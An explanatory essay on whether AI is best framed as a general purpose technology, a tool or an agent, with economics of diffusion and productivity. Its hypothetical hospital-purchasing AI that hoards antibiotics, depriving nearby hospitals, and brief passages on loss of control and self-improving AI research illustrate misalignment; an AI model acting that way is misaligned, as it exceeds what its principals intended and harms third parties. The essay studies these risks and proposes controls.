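# AI as a general purpose technology, a tool or an agent: how the framing shapes which risks are seen

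## What does it mean to see AI as a general purpose technology, a tool or an agent?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the science and technology of machines that do sophisticated information processing, from recognising faces and translating text to writing software. Researchers, officials and companies disagree about how it will change society, partly because they start with different pictures of it. Many economists see AI as a general purpose technology like electricity or the steam engine, meaning one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Others see it as a tool, which produces an answer and leaves a person to act on it. Many researchers who worry about AI escaping human control see it as an agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal.

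Seeing AI as a general purpose technology, a tool or an agent is a framing. It determines which questions people ask about AI, which harms they look for and whom they expect to act, often before anyone has looked at the evidence. An official who sees AI as a general purpose technology, like electricity, will want to know how fast firms are adopting it and which workers are losing out. An engineer who sees the same product as an agent will want to know what goal it has and whether anyone can stop it.

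"AI is a tool" can be a description of the systems people use now, a prediction about the systems they will use in ten years, or a prescription that companies should build AI so that it stays a tool. These claims need different evidence. Anyone can check the description against the products on sale. No one can confirm the prediction yet, though present trends bear on it. Measurement alone can't settle the prescription, because it also depends on what people value and what they are willing to give up. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, they might believe that today's systems already act as agents and, for that reason, want developers to go back to building tools.

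### Dafoe's three perspectives

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, made an early attempt to sort these views of AI. He wrote *AI Governance* (2020) mainly for longtermists, people who give great weight to humanity's long-run future. In it, he described three perspectives on advanced AI.

The superintelligence perspective starts from a single AI agent, or a handful of them, with cognitive abilities far beyond any human's. Dafoe traced it to writers such as Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell. The danger is that humans lose control of such an agent and perhaps go extinct, so the priority is to make the agent safe before it arrives. Competition makes that harder, because developers who believe the winner takes everything have a strong incentive to cut corners. Dafoe thought the perspective most useful for scenarios of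 fast takeoff, in which AI improves very quickly, for instance by improving itself. He also noted the common criticism that it assumes a great deal about what advanced AI will be like. In his view, the scenario it describes would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, but one could also happen in other ways.

In the AI ecology perspective, Dafoe asked readers to imagine a diverse, worldwide population of AI systems rather than one dominant machine. Some are like agents, and others are more like services or corporations. Together, or working with people, they outperform unaided humans at strategically important tasks. One of his examples is Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes a world where machine agents have displaced humans economically without any single moment of takeover. The other is Eric Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services*, which describes many superhuman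 but narrow services. Drexler expected these to be easier to build safely than one unified agent.

The general purpose technology perspective requires the fewest assumptions about the machines. On this view, even mundane AI could reduce labour's share of income, make surveillance and repression cheaper, concentrate markets in fewer firms, shift military power and undermine nuclear stability. Dafoe judged that, of his perspectives, this one is closest to what most economists and policy analysts believe.

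Dafoe wrote that the perspectives are "not mutually exclusive", and that even someone who fears superintelligence above all needs to understand the political and economic landscape in which it would appear. The perspectives do seem compatible as descriptions of the world, since AI could spread through the economy like electricity for years and later produce a superintelligent agent. But they still compete for money and attention, as Dafoe's own advice shows. The more a person expects one agent to gain a decisive advantage soon, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. Someone who expects trouble from labour markets and arms competition has reason to work with a much wider group, including social scientists and existing institutions. Dafoe recommended a broad portfolio of research because he was uncertain which dynamics would matter most.

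### Role in society, and who acts

"General purpose technology" describes AI's role in society, meaning how many activities depend on it and what other changes it sets off, while "tool" and "agent" describe who decides and who acts when a particular AI system runs. AI can therefore be a general purpose technology whether a given system is a tool or an agent.

Dafoe (2022), in the later handbook chapter *AI Governance*, discusses general purpose technologies separately from tools and agents. He defines a general purpose technology as one that provides a valuable input to many processes and enables important complementary innovations, which leaves open who makes the decisions. He discusses tools and agents elsewhere in the chapter, where he treats AI as an "intelligence technology", an innovation in the ability to solve cognitive tasks. These technologies fall on a spectrum. At one end are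 tools such as the abacus, the dictionary and the notepad, which are narrow and have no effect until a person uses them. At the other end are systems and agents, which are more general and more autonomous. Systems include markets and bureaucracies, while Dafoe reserves "agent" for entities that behave more like coherent seekers of goals, such as a corporation, a military general staff or a monarch's chief adviser.

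So a general purpose technology can consist of agents. If software agents came to handle purchasing, scheduling and complaints in most firms, AI would be a general purpose technology and most of the systems in use would be agents. People who compare AI to electricity may overlook this because they assume, without arguing for it, that AI will be as passive as a dynamo. The economic concept does not require a general purpose technology to be passive. Some lists of these technologies include the domestication of animals, and animals can act without a person approving each step.

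Dafoe's spectrum also treats narrowness and lack of autonomy as one property, though a system can have either without the other. A chatbot that only answers questions, on any subject, is general but leaves every action to its user. High-frequency trading programs are narrow, yet they trade without a person approving each trade. For AI, it is therefore more useful to distinguish tools from agents by who decides to act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew this contrast in 2012. Tool AI computes and reports an answer or plan, and a person decides whether to act on it. Agent AI chooses and carries out actions toward a goal with little or no approval of each step.

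One more term invites confusion. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to produce, write about "general-purpose AI", by which they mean models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. That is a property of one system. "General purpose technology" describes a whole technology's place in the economy, and neither implies the other. A model that could do a thousand tasks would still be general-purpose AI if hardly any firm used it. Image recognition does one kind of task, but it could spread through factories, farms and clinics and prompt new inventions in each of them. (Economists shorten "general purpose technology" to GPT, which most people now know as the name of OpenAI's models.)

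### The normal technology view

The most prominent recent position treats AI as both a general purpose technology and a tool. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and they offer it as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They hold that AI is a powerful general purpose technology, like electricity and the internet, whose effects will take decades to unfold, and that it is a tool which people can and should keep under control. Their central claim is that many steps separate a gain in AI capability from its effect on society, and that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so people have many points at which to intervene. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that "normal" is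 not meant to reassure, because powerful technologies have regularly had social effects that nobody predicted. They give the spread of AI companions as a recent example. A critic can agree that AI will spread slowly but doubt that it will remain a tool.

### Kinds of risk

Arguments about the framings rely on a small vocabulary for harm:

- **Misuse risk** is harm that a person does deliberately with AI.
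- **Accident risk** is unintended harm from an AI system that its makers or users could in principle have prevented.
- **Structural risk** is harm that arises from how a technology changes incentives and institutions, with no single person or system at fault.
- **Misalignment** is an AI system pursuing something other than what its developers or users intended.

Structural risk is the least familiar of these. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed it in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because they thought analysts who sorted every danger into misuse or accident saw only the last step before the harm. They ask whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. Changing a malicious person's motives or access can prevent misuse, and making an engineer more careful or competent can prevent an accident, but a structural risk stays about the same whichever individual behaves better. They cite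 a contested but well-known account of the First World War, in which Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, yet they may have helped to cause the war. Dafoe's 2020 essay adds the example of the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change without any one culprit.

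Real cases mix the categories. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, which would make the death a plain accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers might have helped, and so would different incentives.

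Misalignment is the hardest category of risk to separate from the others, and experts draw the line in different places. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, a misaligned system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command failed to capture what people wanted; in an accident, the system does not work as designed. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) instead ask whether the system "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent, though they admit that this stretches the word "know" a long way. They call harm without such knowledge a mistake, and they expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes. They compare a misaligned system to an adversary, which describes it as an agent. Bengio and colleagues group risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They class loss of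 control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. The way experts sort risks therefore already reflects, to some degree, how they frame AI.

### An AI that buys a hospital's drugs

Suppose a hospital puts an AI system in charge of buying drugs. The system reads stock levels and surgery schedules, forecasts demand, compares prices and places orders. Staff have told it never to run out of anything and to pay as little as possible. It forecasts a shortage of an injectable antibiotic and orders eight months' supply in an afternoon, before the price can rise. Some of the stock expires on the shelf, and two smaller hospitals nearby cannot get any. People who see AI as a general purpose technology, a tool or an agent would ask different questions about this case.

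| Framing | Who decides? | Where would harm start? | Who could prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Does a pharmacist judge each order, or just click "approve"? | Was the forecast wrong, or did somebody trust it too far or feed it false prices? | Did the vendor test the software, and did the pharmacist have time to check it? |
| Agent | What can the system buy without asking anyone? | Does the goal that staff wrote down differ from what the hospital wanted? | Could the developer have trained it better, and can staff cancel its orders? |
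| General purpose technology | How many hospitals now buy this way, and who sets the rules for them? | What happens to the drug market when they all do? | Could regulators, wholesalers or hospitals acting together change the outcome? |

An investigator who sees the system as a tool begins with the forecast, and similar forecasts have failed in hospitals before. Epic, which makes medical records software, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Its training data included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis, which would not be known at the moment of prediction. A purchasing forecast could fail in the same way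 if its training data included emergency orders that staff had placed only after a shortage began. An auditor could find that error without any theory of the system's goals. The pharmacist's approval protects less than it appears to, because someone who has to sign three hundred orders a day will start to sign by habit. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a rule requiring human approval of every action tends either to make people approve without checking or to lose out to a cheaper and less safe arrangement.

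Now suppose that the forecast was correct. Buying eight months' supply is then a fair way of obeying the instructions, since nobody had mentioned neighbouring hospitals. This is misalignment on a small scale, and better forecasting would make it worse. The remedies are limits on what the system can do: a cap on the size of orders, access only to the purchasing account, and a day's delay during which staff can cancel. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls of this type, including least privilege (giving a system only the access its task requires) and making actions reversible. Such controls only make sense for a system that acts, so Narayanan and Kapoor must mean something broader by "tool" than Karnofsky did. For them, a system can place its own orders and still be a tool, provided that people keep control of it. Some of the dispute over whether AI is a tool or an agent is about what "tool"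 means.

Someone who sees AI as a general purpose technology would look beyond the one hospital. Suppose that several hundred hospitals have bought similar systems, every system follows sensible instructions and every pharmacist pays attention. The systems read the same news about a factory closure, forecast the same shortage and all order early, which causes a much worse shortage than the closure would have. Suppliers may have their own pricing systems that respond within minutes, and Dafoe's ecology perspective is about this kind of interaction. A hospital that tells its system not to order early only runs out sooner than the rest. To change the result, wholesalers would have to ration the drug in proportion to past use, or a health ministry would have to keep a common reserve, and neither measure involves altering the software.

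## What makes a technology general purpose, and does AI qualify?

In *General Purpose Technologies* (1992), a working paper that became a journal article in 1995, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg tried to explain why a few technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor, seem to have driven whole eras of economic growth. Their three criteria were wide use, continuing improvement and "innovational complementarities". A technology spreads widely when it performs a basic function that many products need, and more users adopt it as it becomes cheaper or better. Innovational complementarities mean that progress in the technology and invention in the sectors that use it each raise the return to the other.

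Semiconductors meet all of these criteria. Manufacturers put transistors first into hearing aids, then radios, and later televisions and computers. Each new product enlarged the market for better chips, and better chips made further products possible, such as CT scanners, which must process millions of pieces of data within seconds.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg define innovational complementarities, the least familiar of the criteria, mathematically. Let π be what a user sector earns before paying for its own research. It depends on z, the quality of the technology the sector buys, and T, the level of the sector's own technology. The variables z and T are complementary if ∂²π/∂z∂T > 0, meaning that a higher z increases the sector's gain from a small increase in T. For instance, a hospital that uses AI forecasts to buy drugs has more reason to redesign its storage and ordering when the forecasts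 improve. After the redesign, it will pay more for the next improvement.

Many useful inventions lack this property. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example. Productivity grew faster while people were installing light bulbs, but the extra growth ended once the market was saturated, and output per hour stayed at its new level. A general purpose technology can raise growth for much longer because each improvement leads its users to invent more.

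### Why each side may wait for the other

Complementarity also creates a coordination problem, since each side's investment is worth most when the other invests too. Suppose a developer can pay 5 to improve an AI model and hospitals can pay 5 to rebuild their procedures around it. The total gain is 18 if both invest, 6 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. They split any gain equally. The table shows what each has left after paying for its own investment.

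| | Hospitals invest | Hospitals wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer invests** | Developer 4, hospitals 4 | Developer −2, hospitals 3 |
| **Developer waits** | Developer 3, hospitals −2 | Developer 0, hospitals 0 |

If both invest, each receives 9, pays 5 and keeps 4. A developer that backed out would save the 5 but receive only 3, leaving it with less than 4, and the same is true of the hospitals. The outcome where both invest is therefore stable. The outcome where neither invests is also stable, because a side that invested alone would receive 3 and pay 5. The two sides can stay at zero indefinitely, although both would prefer 4 and neither is making a mistake.

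This helps explain why a technology that works may still start slowly. With these numbers, investing is the better bet for either side only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to invest. Few people will be that confident while the model is unreliable and nobody knows which procedures would suit it. If expectations change, though, both sides can quickly start investing. Sometimes an outside buyer changes those expectations. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg discuss the US Defense Department, which in the 1950s and 1960s promised to buy electronic components well beyond what manufacturers could then make. In the example, if a buyer offered the developer an extra 3 for investing, it would be worth the developer's while to invest even if the hospitals waited, and the hospitals would then do better to invest too.

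Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also conclude that even the best outcome of ordinary market dealings produces too little innovation, because each side pays the whole cost of its own improvements but receives only part of the benefit. Letting the developer charge more doesn't solve this. If the developer took two thirds of every gain, hospitals that invested would receive 6 and keep 1 after costs, while hospitals that waited would keep 2. The hospitals would therefore wait, and the developer would lose money investing alone and stop. Having many user sectors adds a further loss, because each sector's spending helps pay for a better model that all the others can use, but no sector considers that benefit when deciding how much to spend.

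### Testing AI against the criteria

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) was an early and influential attempt to test whether large language models, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT, are general purpose technologies. The title puns on the abbreviation the two share. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They used a US database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks, and they called a task "exposed" if access to a language model would at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. They separated tasks that the model could speed up alone from those that would need additional software built around it. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, each classified the tasks.

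About 15 per cent of tasks were exposed to the model alone. With extra software, the share rose to 47 per cent in the human ratings and 56 per cent in GPT-4's. When the researchers gave half weight to tasks that needed extra software, they estimated that 80 per cent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent in occupations with at least half exposed.

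These results bear mainly on pervasiveness. They reflect what the raters thought was technically possible in 2023, and Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast when anyone would adopt the models. The raters knew language models well but mostly lacked experience of the jobs, and the method gave some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed 81 per cent of the time on which tasks the model could speed up by itself, but the correlation between their answers was only 0.22. Two raters who both answer "no" to most tasks will usually match, so the 81 per cent figure overstates their agreement. The jump from 15 per cent to about half suggests that complementary software matters a great deal, but it can't show that anyone will find the software worth building.

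In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) used employers' job postings because they wanted a test that would work early. Most previous tests relied on patent citations, which take about a decade to become informative. The researchers analysed 202 million US postings from January 2010 to October 2019 and compared 21 technologies that the consultancy Gartner had listed as emerging, including blockchain, 3D printing, robotics and machine learning (methods by which computers learn from data).

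To measure pervasiveness, they calculated how evenly the job postings that mentioned a technology were spread across industries. For continuing improvement, they counted the technology's research postings and calculated their share of all its postings. For innovation in the sectors that use the technology, they calculated how evenly the research postings were spread across industries. Machine learning and a group of related technologies, including data science and natural language processing, consistently ranked at or near the top. Most of the other technologies looked unlikely to become general purpose in their current form.

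The ranking sets no threshold for qualifying, as Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge, so it shows that machine learning was a better candidate than its rivals but not that it qualified. Their measure of improvement is indirect, since a chemist can use machine learning without improving it. Their data also end three years before ChatGPT appeared.

The most thorough recent assessment of generative AI, which produces text, images and code, is *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a peer-reviewed article by Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026). They find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is a general purpose technology, but the evidence is much stronger for some criteria than for others.

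The case that AI qualifies is strongest for continuing improvement. Baily and colleagues don't count a higher score as improvement in the economic sense if it comes only from spending more on training, because they require more output for the same cost. AI has still improved a great deal by that standard. Better algorithms roughly halved the cost of training a comparable model every eight months through 2024. A $349 graphics processor delivered 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 one delivered 15.1 trillion in 2024, so a given amount of computing became nearly 60 times cheaper.

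Pervasiveness is harder to judge. Surveys put the share of firms using AI between 17 and 88 per cent, largely because some cover mostly small firms and others mostly large ones. Use is also uneven. Data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show that programmers and scientists account for far more than their proportional share of Claude prompts, while occupations that employ 87.6 per cent of US workers account for no more than theirs. This pattern fits a technology that many sectors have tried but few have made central to their work, though Claude's users may not be typical of AI users in general.

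The evidence is weakest for innovational complementarities, which matter most to the theory. Baily and colleagues list many inventions that build on generative AI, including ChatGPT's conversational interface, programming assistants, tools for connecting models to robots, and agents that handle medical paperwork. But AI and software companies made most of these. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criterion requires the sectors that buy the technology, such as hospitals, banks and manufacturers, to become more inventive because of it. Patents offer some evidence that this is happening, though software still dominates. The OECD paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (Calvino, Haerle and Liu, 2025) concludes that generative AI appears to meet all the criteria. PPC Land's trade-press report on the OECD analysis, *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, gives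 32,780 generative AI patent applications in software from 2000 to 2023, against 5,994 in life and medical sciences and 1,420 in banking and finance.

Bresnahan himself has been cautious. Baily and colleagues cite his 2024 observation that firms had adopted earlier kinds of AI mostly where doing so required little complementary innovation, for example at companies that had been digital from the start. If generative AI follows the same path, it could be profitable and widely used without setting off the cycle of invention that he and Trajtenberg described. Companies are already spending heavily on data centres and power generation because they expect generative AI to set off that cycle, and they are counting on users to invest as well.

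Generative AI might also be an "invention in the method of invention", which makes research itself more productive, as the microscope did. That would strengthen the case for complementarities, since every sector that does research could benefit. Baily and colleagues report that since 2023 about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research on their conference calls, which is better evidence of interest than of results. They also describe an unresolved dispute over whether these models understand underlying structure or rely on rules of thumb. In their view, a model without such understanding could not formulate fundamental scientific laws.

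### Is the concept too loose?

Some economic historians doubt that "general purpose technology" is a useful category. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey reply to Alexander Field, whom they treat as the representative critic. Field pointed out that the cotton gin arguably had large effects despite having only one purpose, while the felt-tipped pen is general purpose but barely matters. He questioned whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to belong in one category. He also complained that theorists got the history wrong, for instance by treating the dynamo, rather than what he thought was the critical invention behind commercial electric power, the steam turbine, as the key advance. Even supporters of the concept disagree about whether only two or three technologies have qualified since the industrial revolution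 or many more.

Bekar and colleagues reply with a stricter definition, building on a 2005 book by the same three economists. They define a general purpose technology as a body of knowledge that develops over time, so they think it is a mistake to look for the one machine that started it. It must develop together with the technologies that support it, make many new inventions possible, and contribute to social, political or economic transformation. It must also have no close substitutes, have applications across much of the economy, and grow out of a crude early form. The felt-tipped pen fails because a pencil or a ballpoint would usually do. The cotton gin is not a counterexample, since the theory allows inventions that aren't general purpose technologies to have large effects. Bekar and colleagues accept that some cases will be borderline, but note that economists find it useful to talk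 about monopolies and oligopolies even though the number of firms in a market varies continuously.

That defence of the category is reasonable, but it doesn't settle borderline cases, and AI looks like one under this definition. To show that electricity has no close substitutes, Bekar and colleagues imagine removing it and ask what would stop working. If generative AI disappeared, many firms would be slower and some new products would vanish, but people and older software could take over most of the work. A defender could answer that water wheels and horses could substitute for early steam engines too, and that dependence takes time to develop.

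Even on that account, general purpose technologies are recognized in hindsight. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer clearly was not a general purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but that it did not become one at any precise moment. Promising candidates can also fail. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right characteristics but have never become efficient enough to spread through the economy. Goldfarb and colleagues note that researchers have also proposed blockchain, 3D printing and the internet of things, generally citing only evidence of wide use. Judging whether AI qualifies therefore partly means forecasting what its users will invent. Prytkova and Vannuccini (2021) agree that AI deserves a special status among technologies but would classify it as a "large technical system", a term that historians apply to networks such as the electricity grid.

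### What follows if AI qualifies

If AI does qualify, much of its economic value will depend on changes its users make, not only on better models. Governments that want the benefits would have to consider the incentives of hospitals, schools and factories as well as those of AI companies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg warn that measures to increase a developer's profits, such as stronger intellectual property rights, can reduce its customers' incentive to innovate. Calvino and colleagues also think the full gains depend on policy.

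The label doesn't determine how quickly any of this will happen. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, an early theoretical paper, describes a cycle in which productivity grows slowly or falls until enough complementary inputs exist, then takes off. But Bekar and colleagues show that later models of general purpose technologies predict neither a slowdown nor a surge. They count the laser as a general purpose technology because astronomers, shops and hospitals all use it. It fitted into the existing economy, so it caused no great economic disruption. If AI systems could take over existing tasks without much reorganisation, AI might spread more like the laser than like electricity, which required factories to change their layout. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need evidence about how much reorganisation AI requires to support their expectation that it will take decades to transform the economy.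 Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, also expects the full effect to take time, but bases this on the history of earlier technologies.

A harmful technology can still be general purpose, so calling AI one doesn't imply that it is safe. The criteria concern how widely people use a technology, how fast it improves and how much invention it encourages. Bekar and colleagues classify the three-masted sailing ship as a general purpose technology. It made possible a vast expansion of ocean trade and encouraged the development of marine insurance and joint-stock companies, but that trade also carried enslaved people from West Africa to the colonies. AI can also be general purpose without being a tool. Baily and colleagues count agents that pursue goals autonomously among the innovations that generative AI has made possible,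 so if such agents spread, AI would meet the criteria more clearly but be harder to describe as a tool.

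## How quickly would AI change the economy if it followed earlier technologies?

If AI followed the path of electricity, most of its economic effect would arrive decades after the first useful products. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly that, because AI has to pass through four stages before it changes how people produce things. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of the technology, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. Narayanan and Kapoor describe limits on speed at every stage.

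### A speed limit at each stage

Invention can slow down when researchers crowd around popular ideas. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that ideas turn over as quickly. The field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that it is harder for new ideas to gain attention in fields that publish more. The cost of computing also limits which methods researchers can try.

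Turning a method into a product takes longer where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving and the driving produced better data. That took more than two decades, because crashes are dangerous, while AlphaZero could lose games harmlessly. In offices, another obstacle is that employees carry much of an organisation's knowledge in their heads, so developers may have to repeat the learning process in each industry, or even in each firm.

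Adoption takes time because people have to change their habits and are cautious where lives or liberty are at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. A study they discuss found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

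According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, AI would change the economy slowly even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because a better model still has to be turned into a product and organisations have to learn to use it. Most of the argument therefore depends on adoption and diffusion, and its main historical evidence comes from American factories.

### How factories electrified

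Thomas Edison opened his first central generating stations in the early 1880s. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1899, and took about two more decades to reach half. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) puts the share at about 78 per cent in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor. David wanted to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much, and he pointed out that his readers in 1990 were as close in time to the first memory chips as people in 1900 had been to Edison's lamp.

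A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes how owners electrified in three stages. At first they replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shaft. Then they divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor. Finally they removed the shafts and gave every machine its own motor. Electricity saved only a little energy, but owners gained more from reorganising the factory, which let them produce more with the same workers and equipment.

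David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that the last stage let factory owners put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved through quickly. Owners could also change one department without stopping the whole plant. American manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

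Factory owners had sensible reasons to wait. Their old buildings still worked and were rarely worth scrapping, and electricity from the regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. The surge also had a cause unrelated to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers for longer. David and Wright attribute the boom of the 1920s to the combination of new factories and these changes in the labour market.

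Some of these causes of delay apply to AI better than others. Firms probably have to redesign work to get the most from it. But an office can use an AI model on computers it already owns, whereas a factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electric motors often needed a new building. The history of electrification is good evidence that AI's benefits will lag behind its inventions, but weaker evidence that the lag will be 40 years.

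### Why productivity may fall first

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain how a useful technology can make productivity look worse before it looks better. Firms that adopt it have to invest in training, data and new procedures. Official statistics include the labour this takes but mostly leave out what it creates, since a firm doesn't sell its improved procedures.

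Suppose a firm has 100 workers, who each make one unit a year. For two years, it assigns 10 of them to redesign its work around AI. In the third year, those 10 return to production, and from then on each of the 100 workers makes 6 per cent more than before.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in production | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Units made | 100 | 90 | 106 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
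| Output per worker if the redesign counts as output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent and then jumps by almost 18 per cent, so a graph of it looks like a J. The fall understates what the firm produced, because the workers on the redesign were making something valuable. The jump overstates the improvement, since the lasting gain is only 6 per cent and required 20 years of labour. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that US productivity in 2017 would have been about 16 per cent above the official figure if such investments in computers and software had been counted.

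The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. Firms may be busy reorganising, or AI may not be helping them much. To tell which, economists would need to measure how much firms are spending on reorganisation.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used) by about 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 per cent a year. He calculated this by multiplying the share of economic activity that AI affects by the average cost saving in the affected tasks.

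Acemoglu used the work of Eloundou and colleagues to estimate that AI could affect tasks worth 19.9 per cent of the economy. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years, which left 4.6 per cent of the economy. Experiments with workers suggested that AI saved about 27 per cent of labour costs. Since labour is only a little over half of total costs, he put the total saving at about 14.4 per cent. The forecast follows from multiplying the two results:

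0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent.

Doubling either the share of the economy affected or the cost saving would double the forecast, but the share, 4.6 per cent, is especially doubtful. If firms automated all the exposed tasks, the gain would be 2.9 per cent, more than four times as large. The forecast assumes they would automate only 23 per cent, a figure from research on computer vision, where a firm may have to pay for a system built for a single task. A language model can do many tasks without a separate system for each, so firms might find more of them worth automating. If AI eliminated all the labour costs in 4.6 per cent of the economy, the gain would be about 2.5 per cent. Acemoglu thought his main figure was more likely to be too high than too low, because the experiments covered fairly easy tasks, and he gave 0.53 per cent as an estimate that allowed for harder ones. Penn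 Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework but assumes that AI affects more occupations, and more strongly.

A forecast of such a small gain is almost impossible to check early. If the gain arrived evenly, it would be about 0.13 per cent after two years, too little to separate from other changes in productivity.

The formula also omits AI's contribution to research, which may be its most important effect. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu dismisses this contribution in a single sentence. Cheaper customer service raises productivity once, but faster research could raise it every year. The critique suggests that even a mild change, in which more fields made advances using deep learning and a lot of computing power, could double productivity growth.

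### If AI does the research

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018), argued that deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, might be an "invention in the method of invention". If so, it could speed up AI research itself, among other fields. Other technologies have also contributed to their own improvement. Better computer chips, for instance, let engineers run better tools for designing chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes academics and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, think AI may differ in how much of the work it could take over (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). If AI replaced most AI researchers, each improvement would add to the research workforce, which could then produce the next improvement sooner.

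This possibility is the main point on which Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals still have no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but the group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot today, without waiting the months a hospital may take to decide whether to buy prediction software.

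The doctors' behaviour shows that people can start using AI quickly, but it does not show that hospitals treat more patients. The doctors may have adopted AI without reorganising their work, like the factory owners who attached an electric motor to the old shaft. The AI Futures Project has a stronger argument, which is that AI companies know how to use AI, face little regulation, and can put a new model to work on their own research as soon as it is ready. Moving from product to adoption to reorganisation is usually slow, but inside these companies it takes very little time.

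The group also disputes the lesson from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken two decades because current AI learns poorly from limited data, which research could improve. This is a good reason not to assume that other uses of AI will take as long. The argument is weaker for medicine, because a drug trial has to last long enough for the drug to work or fail, however clever the scientist is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no sudden point at which AI begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project agrees that the increase will be continuous, but points out that continuous growth can be exponential.

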